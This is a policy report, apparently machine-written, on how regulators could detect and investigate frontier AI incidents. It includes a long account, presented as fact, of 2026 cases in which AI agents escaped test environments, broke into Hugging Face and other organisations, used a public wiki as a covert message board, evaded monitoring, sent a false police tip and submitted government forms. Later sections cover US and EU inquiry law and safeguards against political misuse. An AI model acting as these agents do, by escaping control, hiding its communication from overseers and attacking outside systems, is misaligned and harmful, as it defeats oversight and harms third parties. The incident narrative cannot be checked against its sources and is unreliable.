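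| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A developer's incident report, due in 72 hours | Review by a new oversight office; no apparent inspection power | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea | A suspected violation, a report or a complaint | Document demands and entry to company premises | 30 million won, with no fines in the first year |
| EU AI Act | Nothing for an information request; insufficient information or concern about systemic risk for an evaluation | Information requests and model access, including source code; no on-site inspection for models alone | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
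| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A set schedule of audits, and incident reports due in 72 hours | Independent auditors and licensed verifiers with access to records, systems and staff | $1 million per violation per day |
| Warner–Schatz (bill) | A planned release, 45 days ahead, and incident reports | Model access for an AI Safety Board | Enforceable standards; no published figure |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (bill) | Coverage as an advanced AI system | Evaluation by the Department of Energy | At least $1 million a day |

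## How regulators learned of the 2026 laboratory incidents

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. It turned out to be a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, which had broken out of a security test. Over the next three months, similar cases came to light at Anthropic, Google and Meta. California's SB 53 had applied since January and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, so the cases give some evidence of how regulators find out about hidden harms in practice.

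### Who noticed, and when

The table lists the main cases in which OpenAI or Anthropic models reached outside systems or tried to. Many of the dates come from Ortutay's (2026) *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, written for the Associated Press. The two outside testers are Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models but does not regulate them.

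| What happened | When | Who noticed first | When a public authority knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models got into three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | Unclear; by 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board | May | Unclear | Unclear; by 7 September | 4 September |
| OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a software library | May | Unclear; researchers published it | Unclear; OpenAI filed no formal report with the AI Office | 11 September |
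| Agents, possibly OpenAI's, tried to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce | 28 September | 28 September |
| An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics site | 18 June | Apparently OpenAI | Unclear; by 24 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Police, by 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
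| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Apparently Anthropic | Unclear | 9 October |
| Models from both companies acted against outside systems in tests | July | UK AI Security Institute, among others | By 4 August | 4 August |
| OpenAI agents used US government websites in unexpected ways | Not given | OpenAI | Unclear; by 25 September | 25 September |
| An Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website | Not given | Unclear | By 9 October | 9 October |

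Only two of the dated cases became public within about a month. In one, Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. In the other, the UK institute was testing the models when they misbehaved, and it documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The remaining dated cases took at least 83 days to become public, counting from the earliest known event, and the first attempt on the Canadian archive took four months.

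No public account credits a regulator with noticing any of the cases first or mentions a whistleblower going to a regulator. Some insiders talked to journalists. CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies* reports that, at the end of July, unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI's review had found further escapes. Journalists also forced some disclosures. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) says OpenAI acknowledged the German wiki case after a Reuters report. The company had kept quiet about it for weeks, according to *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026).

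### Why the victims rarely raised the alarm

Hugging Face was unusually well placed to notice an intrusion. It used AI to sort its security alerts, then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company told the police and concluded that AI agents had carried out the attack, though it did not know which model powered them.

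*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of that notice to ask whether the attack had affected it. Four days later, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about stolen credentials it had found during an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that its own agents were the intruders. This was a misattributed harm, because the victim knew what had happened but only the developer's records could show who was responsible. Hugging Face could not have named a company if it had complained to an AI regulator in those first days.

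*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. One of these intrusions went unnoticed even though it had reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's real data. Two organisations are a very small sample. If victims detected half of all intrusions, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both had missed theirs.

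Other outsiders treated the effects as routine nuisances. The Philadelphia police website marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, an online software library automatically removed a harmful file that a model had uploaded, and Anthropic later told the library's staff about it. Neither the police nor the library's staff had reason at the time to suspect an AI laboratory, so they had no complaint to make about one.

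### What active searching found

Most of the cases with a known discoverer were found through deliberate searches, but not by regulators. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure, which followed a notice from Hugging Face, one of the victims.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had gained access to real organisations' systems. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the review, identified the incidents by the second, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The public learned of them three days later, a week after the review began. The earliest incident dated from April, so the company had held the evidence for about three months without looking at it closely enough.

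A small random sample would also have been unlikely to include any of the six runs. An inspector who read 100 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 0.4% chance of seeing at least one of them. For a 50% chance, the inspector would have had to read about 15,400 runs, and for 95% about 55,400. A small sample works when a company has altered one record in a hundred, as in the earlier example of falsified safety tests, but here only about one run in 23,500 was relevant. To find events this rare, a regulator would need to search all the records automatically, or require the developer to do so and then test whether the developer's search works.

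A company's review can also miss incidents outside its scope. The model that gave the Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Anthropic began its review five days later, but the review covered cybersecurity tests. The company did not disclose the tip until October.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

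- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call responders advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **5 July:** a second alert led staff to evidence that agents had compromised an internal system. They took it offline that day.
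- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.
- **11–13 July:** agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **19 July:** OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network and began the investigation that led to Hugging Face.

In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or its significance. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

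A regulator with access to the alerts could have asked questions two weeks before the break-in, but no existing law required that they be reported to one. If a law had required a report of the June alert within 72 hours, officials would have received it by 30 June, eleven days before the attack began. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the attack.

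Even a short reporting deadline depends on the developer recognising an incident. Responders who saw no need to stop a test would probably not have reported it to a government either. A law could avoid this problem by requiring developers to report specific events, such as any unauthorised internet access by a model under test, whether or not staff think they are important. An inspector who asked for the list of security alerts would also have found both entries without relying on the staff's judgement.

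California's SB 53 did not require a report of the attack on Hugging Face, because the law counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the July disclosures triggered the law and that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen it.

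### Tens of thousands of incidents

The public cases are a small part of what the companies were investigating. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had acted in ways outside evaluators would consider problematic. These episodes included escapes from test environments, attempts to avoid monitoring, and hijacked websites. Many were not yet public, and the total could grow.

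This number comes from unnamed sources and covers very different events. Some happened in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, some attempts failed, and most caused no known real-world harm. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, but it could not complete the task without escaping.

Incident counts are large partly because the companies run so many tests. If a company ran 500,000 tests and a model misbehaved in 4% of them, it would have 20,000 incidents to review. Anthropic's July review, which looked for real damage outside the laboratory, found it in six of 141,006 runs. Both kinds of count can be accurate, so a law that requires developers to report "incidents" has to specify whether it means misbehavior in tests or damage outside the laboratory.

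A regulator could not usefully read all 20,000 reports as they arrive, because at half an hour each they would occupy about six officials for a year. It could instead ask for immediate reports of any event that involved an outside system, and for regular totals of the rest by type. The totals would let it see whether one kind of misbehaviour was becoming more common and which developer had the most incidents.

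Those totals would still cover only the episodes developers had detected, and would miss any that no monitor flagged and no victim noticed. The companies had started to look for cases, and several of those they found dated from the spring, so the surge in known cases after July doesn't show that models had become worse.

### How the AI Office responded

Before August, the AI Office relied on cooperation and informal dialogue with the companies. On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of the riskiest models had to answer additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce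 systemic risks and to report serious incidents.

The AI Office sent the requests to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that were not already in informal contact with it, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Some concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. In September, the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. Around the same time, the AI Office opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was then testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

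The duty to report incidents had mixed results. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 7 September 2026) quoted Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the German wiki. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay", as the Act requires, or only after the press had learned of the incident.

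OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems attack, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act leaves unclear how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. The Code of Practice doesn't settle the matter, since its deadlines did not cover an event like the one on the wiki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

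#### Why OpenAI and Anthropic received requests

OpenAI and Anthropic had given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews report. In a speech on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

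The Office also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. The answer matters because lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents, which happened during testing. The Act excludes testing before a provider puts a model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

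An unnamed Commission official agreed that the AI Office would not police tests themselves, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, a company with global operations. The OpenAI incident also affected customers in the EU.

Under the official's interpretation, the Office could act on the Hugging Face case only because the agents got out and affected somebody. It still could not act on the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, because everything they revealed happened inside OpenAI. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the Commission's plans suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument is hardest to make about the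 model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face, an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

The same sources said the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. Publicly, a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. It had not established a violation by early December. If it opens a case and the companies challenge it in court, judges may have to decide how far the Act applies to activity inside a laboratory.

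Virkkunen also met the scientific panel, the independent experts who can send the Office a qualified alert. They warned her that leading laboratories had inadequate security and safety practices and that many incidents might be going unreported. No public account mentions a formal alert from the panel.

### How Washington responded

The White House announced a voluntary accord with technology executives on 29 September. The accord did not open an inquiry or require any company to answer questions.

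On 9 October, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to notify the government immediately of any rogue behaviour and to correct it. An Anthropic test model had already submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesperson quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). This is probably the same incident in which, according to Anthropic, a model submitted government forms instead of stopping before the last step.

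The directive required companies to report incidents at once, whereas the laws described above allowed 72 hours or 15 days. But a task force cannot create new fines without a statute, and a system that relies on developers to report can fail when staff do not recognise the importance of the warnings they see, as happened at OpenAI.

The FTC, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the task force, was the first American agency known to have used compulsory powers over these incidents. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long, to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. The demands asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency planned to send demands to other AI organisations and to make executives testify. An FTC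 spokesperson confirmed the demands, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation had begun in the summer.

The request for marketing materials reflects the limits of the FTC's mandate. The agency was looking for violations of consumer protection law, so it probably has to link an incident to something that misled or harmed consumers. The law might cover a company that told customers its safeguards were strong and then lost control of a model, but it might not cover even a very dangerous escape if no consumer was harmed and no advertisement was contradicted.

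A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit meritless. Like the FTC, the nonprofit could act only because the attack had already become public.

### Self-initiated in law and in fact

None of these official actions legally needed a complaint, but only one began without a specific incident behind it.

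| Action | Self-initiated in law? | Self-initiated in fact? |
|---|---|---|
| EU requests to more than 30 providers, 24 August | Yes | Mostly; the Office asked many companies as soon as it had the power |
| EU requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | No; they followed the companies' disclosures |
| White House accord, 29 September | Neither; it was a voluntary agreement | Neither |
| Directive to report incidents, 9 October | Neither; it was an order to report | No; it followed an incident on a government website |
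| FTC demands, 14 October | Yes | Apparently not; public disclosures came first |

The August requests resemble a police patrol, although the AI Office asked for documents and did not inspect anything. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and the FTC's demands were for-cause inquiries, but the power to act without a complaint still mattered. The Texas attorney general would have needed a Texas resident to file a complaint first, and Hugging Face could not have done so because a company is not a consumer under the Texas law.

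These events provide little evidence about whether inspections by regulators would have found the incidents sooner. Most of the known cases happened before the AI Office gained powers of compulsion on 2 August, and California's law does not provide for inspections. The UK institute's findings suggest that officials who test models themselves can find misbehaviour quickly, but such tests could not have uncovered the message board on OpenAI's internal network.

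### Reviewers the companies invited

After the July incidents, OpenAI worked with METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and with Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. When Anthropic announced its three incidents, it was discussing a similar review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts and some access to the models involved.

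METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and concluded from them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A regulator that relied on published documents could not have reached that conclusion.

This kind of review depends on whether the company is willing to share its evidence. A company with poor monitoring might not invite a reviewer, so voluntary reviews probably make the industry look better than it is. A regulator with compulsory powers could request the same kind of material from every developer, including reluctant ones.

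## Legal limits and political misuse

In October 2026 the FTC could send OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each without first receiving a complaint. American courts have let agencies demand documents this way since the 1940s. The courts set stricter conditions for officials to enter a building, and since 2025 they have blocked several demands that looked like punishment for speech.

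### Demands for documents

*Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946) began when the head of the Wage and Hour Division subpoenaed newspaper publishers' records to find out whether they were obeying federal wage law. The publishers argued that he first had to show that the law covered them, and that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protected them from a speculative search of their records. The Supreme Court sided with the division. Officials did not need probable cause because nobody had entered or searched the publishers' premises. They needed only authorisation from Congress for the inquiry and a request for relevant documents that was not too broad or vague.

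The Court went further in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to stop coordinating their prices, and some years later it required them to file detailed reports showing that they were complying. The companies argued that the agency had no authority to demand the reports. The Court compared the FTC to a grand jury, which may investigate on suspicion or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. A demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the request is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

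Under these two rulings, Congress could let an AI regulator question every frontier developer without suspecting any of them. Statutes set tighter limits, such as the rule that an FTC civil investigative demand must name the suspected violation. The Paperwork Reduction Act also generally requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more companies identical questions, although investigations of specific companies are exempt. In each of its three recent Section 6(b) studies, the FTC questioned fewer than ten companies. A regulator that wanted to question all dozen or so frontier developers every year would need either that approval or an exemption in its own statute.

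### Entering a building

In 1975 an OSHA inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. When the owner asked whether anyone had complained, the inspector said no, the company had turned up in the agency's selection process. The owner then asked for a search warrant and refused to let the inspector in because he didn't have one.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for the owner in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), but it made warrants easy to get. OSHA could get one by showing a judge specific evidence of a violation, as in a for-cause inquiry, or by showing that it had chosen the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, as in a routine inspection. An AI regulator that visited every frontier developer once a year would meet the second condition almost automatically, because it would not be choosing among them.

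*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city rule that made hotels show their guest records to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down 5–4 because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. The review can be brief and is required only if the hotel objects. Officers who fear that someone will alter the records can guard them until the hearing or get a warrant without notifying the hotel first.

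The Court recognises an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* it listed only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. Frontier AI is unlikely to qualify while most American law on it consists of reporting duties. Any inspection law should therefore provide for pre-compliance review, which lets a company object to a judge before it must comply. The law should also provide for an order preserving the relevant logs until the judge rules, to stop the company from deleting them in the meantime.

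### European limits

European courts ask whether an intrusion is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission information request to a cement maker because the stated reasons were too vague. The Commission had inspected the industry more than two years earlier and should by then have been able to explain its suspicions. In 2023 the Court annulled the decisions behind surprise inspections of French supermarket groups because the Commission had not properly recorded the supplier interviews that led to them. An agency that acts on tips needs to keep records of them that a court can examine.

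Companies can challenge the Commission's binding AI Act decisions in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Suing does not normally suspend a decision, so a company may have to comply before the judges rule. In the United States, the FTC must go to court to enforce a civil investigative demand. This gives the recipient more time, but it also lets a careless agency leave a demand pending for months.

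### Media Matters v. FTC

Media Matters, a left-wing nonprofit that monitors the media, reported in November 2023 that Elon Musk's social network, X, had placed advertisements next to antisemitic posts. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued. Stephen Miller, now a senior White House official, wrote online that there were more than two dozen conservative state attorneys general. Missouri and Texas soon opened inquiries, and federal courts blocked both states' demands as likely retaliation.

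The FTC sent its own demand on 20 May 2025. According to the D.C. Circuit's order in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the sixteen-page demand sought twenty categories of material, including the group's budgets and its methods for evaluating news sources. It omitted the legally required description of a suspected violation. The FTC had attached only a general resolution, adopted 16 months before the article, that authorised inquiries into violations of any law the agency enforces.

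In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand, finding that Media Matters would likely prove the FTC had issued it in retaliation for the article, in violation of the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused 2–1 to lift her order during the appeal. The majority noted that the demand was broad, came without an explanation and was part of a two-year series of actions against the group. It also cited statements Andrew Ferguson made before he became FTC chairman about investigating advertiser boycotts and "progressives" who fight disinformation, and noted that he had hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters. The judges stressed that the finding was preliminary and the facts unusual.

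In dissent, Judge Justin Walker noted that sixteen other organisations had received demands in the same inquiry, which asked whether advertisers had illegally agreed to boycott certain media outlets. He wrote that no decision-maker at the FTC had publicly mentioned Media Matters beforehand, whereas Lina Khan had criticised Facebook by name many times before she led the agency, which pursued Facebook in court. His comparison is a fair warning, because officials often win their posts by promising to investigate something. If such promises were enough to defeat a demand, a regulator who had once warned about OpenAI could never demand information from it. The FTC's initial failure to explain its demand is better evidence of bad faith, since an agency with a genuine antitrust purpose could have stated it in one paragraph. The FTC added an explanation seven weeks later, after Media Matters had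 sued.

The appeals court never ruled on the injunction itself. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the court heard argument on 13 April 2026, the FTC withdrew the demand and asked to drop its appeal a week later, and the court dismissed the appeal on 4 May. The FTC's stated reason for withdrawing was that it had settled with three advertising agencies and no longer needed the documents, as quoted in MLex's *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit* (2026). Media Matters (2026) called the outcome a "complete and total victory" and said the FTC had feared another loss.

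Under the settlement, the FTC promised not to send a comparable demand, and each side paid its own costs (Bensur, 2026, *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit*). The agency also withdrew its demands to NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, two organisations that rate the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard still wanted a court order against the agency. It argued that the advertising settlement had widened the retaliation, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

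Media Matters had spent eleven months under the demand. Its staff told the court that partners had stopped communicating with it, that it was struggling to keep employees and that it was publishing less research. A court order that stops an agency from enforcing a demand cannot undo losses like these.

### Suing before the agency does

Recipients of FTC demands normally can't challenge them in court until the agency asks a court to enforce them. The D.C. Circuit let Media Matters sue earlier because the demand was already harming its speech. On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court took a similar view of state subpoenas in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*.

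New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion, asking for its donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers. Lower courts dismissed the nonprofit's suit because no state court had yet ordered it to comply. The Supreme Court reversed, 9–0. According to King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), the Court reasoned that the demand could frighten donors away as soon as it arrived, so the injury began then. The Court decided only that the nonprofit could sue, and left open whether the subpoena was lawful.

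The nonprofit's lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom say the state cited no complaints or other evidence before sending the subpoena. Fischer reports in *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* that Democratic officials in several states had opened similar inquiries. Both parties have therefore been accused of using self-initiated inquiries against their opponents.

Subpoena recipients still rarely win on the merits. National Law Review (2025) describes the standard for enforcing a subpoena as low and improper purpose as hard to prove. It reported two unusual rulings that cancelled Justice Department subpoenas over gender-affirming care, but an appeals court sided with the government in one of those disputes in August 2026. The Advocate's *Appeals court allows Trump DOJ investigation of transgender telehealth provider to resume* (2026) quotes Judge Carlos Bea's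 view that the goal of ending such care is not in itself improper.

Two other groups, the Endocrine Society and the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), did persuade a judge that the FTC was retaliating. Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked the agency's demands to both in May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups*, 2026). The following month the FTC and four states sued WPATH in Texas, alleging that it had misled parents (Pineda 2026). According to the FTC's *Plaintiffs Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), the agency had already withdrawn the blocked demand. An agency whose demand is blocked can still sue on the evidence it has, unless another court stops it.

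A regulator may pursue a policy that a company dislikes, but it may not investigate a company to punish its speech. An AI regulator would run little legal risk by asking for security alerts, but much more by asking about a chatbot's political answers. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after a report that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, but a company's own choices about what its model should say resemble the editorial decisions at issue in the Media Matters case.

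### The EEOC and diversity programmes

The dispute over the EEOC's recent inquiries is about how its commissioners choose targets, since they clearly have the power to start inquiries. In March 2025 Andrea Lucas, then the agency's acting chair, wrote to 20 large law firms asking about their diversity programmes. The letters did not rest on a charge, so the EEOC could not compel answers under Title VII. Even so, four firms had reached settlements with it within a month. Firms may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from an agency that can sue them.

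The best-documented compulsory inquiry concerns Nike. Lucas filed the charge herself in May 2024. Commissioners file a few dozen such charges in a busy year. *Civil rights agency moves to drop subpoena action against Nike* (Olson, 2026) reports that the charge alleged discrimination against white employees and relied on information Nike had published, including details of its mentoring programmes, its growing number of minority leaders and its goal of 35% minority representation in its corporate workforce by 2025. The EEOC subpoenaed years of data on employment decisions, including how Nike chose people for layoffs, and early in 2026 it asked a federal court in Missouri to enforce the subpoena.

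Nike called the court action a "surprising and unusual escalation" and said it had already handed over thousands of pages. In August 2026 the EEOC dropped the action, saying that Nike had complied, though it was unclear whether the agency received everything it had demanded. No judge ruled on the subpoena's breadth. In another inquiry into diversity policies, a judge ordered Northwestern Mutual to hand over its records (Michelle, 2026, *Judge Orders Northwestern Mutual To Hand Over DEI Records In EEOC Probe*).

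The case for the Nike inquiry is stronger than its critics acknowledge. Title VII protects workers of every race, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that made discrimination claims harder for members of majority groups. An employee excluded from a mentoring scheme may never find out, so a commissioner charge is a reasonable way to investigate such a policy. Nike's own figures also gave Lucas a more specific reason for suspicion than a hunch.

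However, a hiring goal does not show that Nike rejected anyone because of race. Lucas chose the company during a public campaign against diversity policies, which makes it hard to tell whether the evidence or the campaign led her to choose it. The inquiry was also expensive for Nike before anyone had established a violation, and the enforcement action made public an investigation that the EEOC would normally keep confidential.

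Requiring a complaint would have done little to prevent this. In December 2025 Lucas posted a message urging white men who had experienced discrimination to file complaints. An official with a large following can find a complainant for almost any inquiry, just as a single user's complaint could satisfy the Texas rule for AI companies.

### Complaints as weapons

Companies have also used complaints against competitors. The FTC alleged in 2017 that the drug maker ViroPharma had made 43 submissions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to delay cheaper versions of its antibiotic Vancocin. The FDA rejected the company's petition in 2012 and approved the cheaper versions the same day, but ViroPharma had kept its monopoly until then. A court dismissed the FTC's case because the conduct had ended years earlier. A frontier developer could similarly send a regulator a series of technical objections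 to a rival's model to try to delay its release.

Organised campaigns can make complaint totals misleading even when nobody lies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, received about 14,000 complaints about indecent programmes in 2002 and more than 240,000 in 2003. According to an FCC estimate reported by the trade magazine *Mediaweek*, one advocacy group, the Parents Television Council, filed 99.8% of the 2003 complaints. The members may well have been sincere, but the total mostly reflected how well the group had organised, so it was almost useless for estimating how many viewers objected.

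AI tools make such campaigns easier, since one person can now write thousands of different complaints in an afternoon. A regulator can count campaigns instead of letters, ask competitors to disclose their interest, and publish how many complaints each organisation sent. It can also use its own powers to check the underlying claim.

A politically motivated inquiry usually does more damage than a malicious complaint, because only the government can compel answers. But the two often occur together, as in the Media Matters case, where officials issued compulsory demands following a powerful company's grievance.

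### Burden, leaks and closeness

An inquiry burdens a small company that builds on frontier models, or a nonprofit that evaluates them, more than it burdens a frontier developer, which can afford lawyers. A regulator can limit the burden by asking first for records the organization already keeps, such as security alerts, and by setting deadlines according to its size. The time an inquiry takes from a few safety engineers may matter more than the legal fees, since the people who can answer the regulator's questions are often the ones who would fix the problem.

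Information that an agency collects can also leak. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and stole companies' unpublished earnings reports, which traders used to make more than $4 million. Stolen model weights or instructions for eliciting dangerous biological advice would do far more harm. An AI regulator should examine such material on the company's premises where possible and take away only its findings. Inspectors who can't keep copies will find it harder to prove a violation later, so the company must preserve the originals.

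Frequent visits create a further risk, because inspectors come to know the people they inspect and may want to work for them. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that an inspector of offshore oil platforms had inspected one company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it. AI regulators will be especially exposed to this risk, because few employers need their inspectors' skills and the developers pay far more than the government. Regulators could reduce the risk by rotating inspectors, having them work in pairs, and barring them from working for a developer for a year or two after inspecting it. Too long a ban would discourage good engineers from joining the regulator.

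### Safeguards and their gaps

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Written purpose | Open-ended searches, and reasons invented after a lawsuit | A hostile inquiry with a plausible reason |
| Neutral selection | Officials choosing enemies, or sparing friends, for routine inspections | Bias in for-cause inquiries, which must single out a company |
| Commission vote | One official's grudge | A majority that shares the grudge |
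| Court enforcement | Demands that are too broad, unauthorised or retaliatory | Harm while the demand is pending, or pressure on companies that prefer to settle |
| Confidentiality | Leaks by staff, and damage to a company's reputation before any finding | Hacking; it can also hide an agency's misconduct |
| Published statistics | Unnoticed neglect or favouritism | A single abusive inquiry |

A written statement of purpose works only if the agency must send it with the demand. The statement should identify the event or risk that prompted the inquiry, the legal duty at stake and the reason for requesting each category of documents. For a routine inspection, it should instead name the selection plan and the date the company was drawn. Officials may have to withhold the details of a tip from the company to protect an employee, but a judge can read them in private.

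The Media Matters demand shows how a vote can become a formality. Before the article existed, the commissioners had approved a resolution broad enough to cover any law they enforce. A statute could require a separate vote for each named target and make general resolutions expire after a year. It should also reserve seats for the minority party, whose members can publish a dissent. The FTC's 2026 order refusing to cancel its demand to the Endocrine Society listed only two commissioners, both Republicans (Ferguson, 2026, *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*). Votes take time, so staff should be able to order a company to preserve evidence without one.

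Courts should have to review an agency's demand by a deadline, such as two weeks, so that a company cannot stall an urgent inquiry and an agency cannot leave a demand against a critic unresolved. Recipients should be able to go to court themselves, because waiting for the agency to do so can also hurt them. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, a court may dismiss an early suit over a state subpoena as premature but refuse to hear a later one because state proceedings have begun.

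To help expose political misuse, published statistics would have to cover how each inquiry began, how long it lasted and how it ended. With only a dozen developers, even a count may reveal who is under investigation, so the regulator could publish the number of routine inspections immediately and the number of for-cause inquiries later. An inspector general who can read the files, and whom the president cannot easily dismiss, would catch abuses that don't show up in the totals.

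Congress can also curb a regulator afterwards, as it did with the FTC in 1980, but it then tends to weaken useful powers along with abusive ones. A statute could prevent some misuse in advance by limiting an AI safety regulator to dangerous capabilities, security and loss of control, and forbidding it to ask about the political views a model expresses. The FTC and the state attorneys general would still have their broader consumer protection laws, so officials could still ask those questions through them.

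## Running both methods together and measuring what they miss

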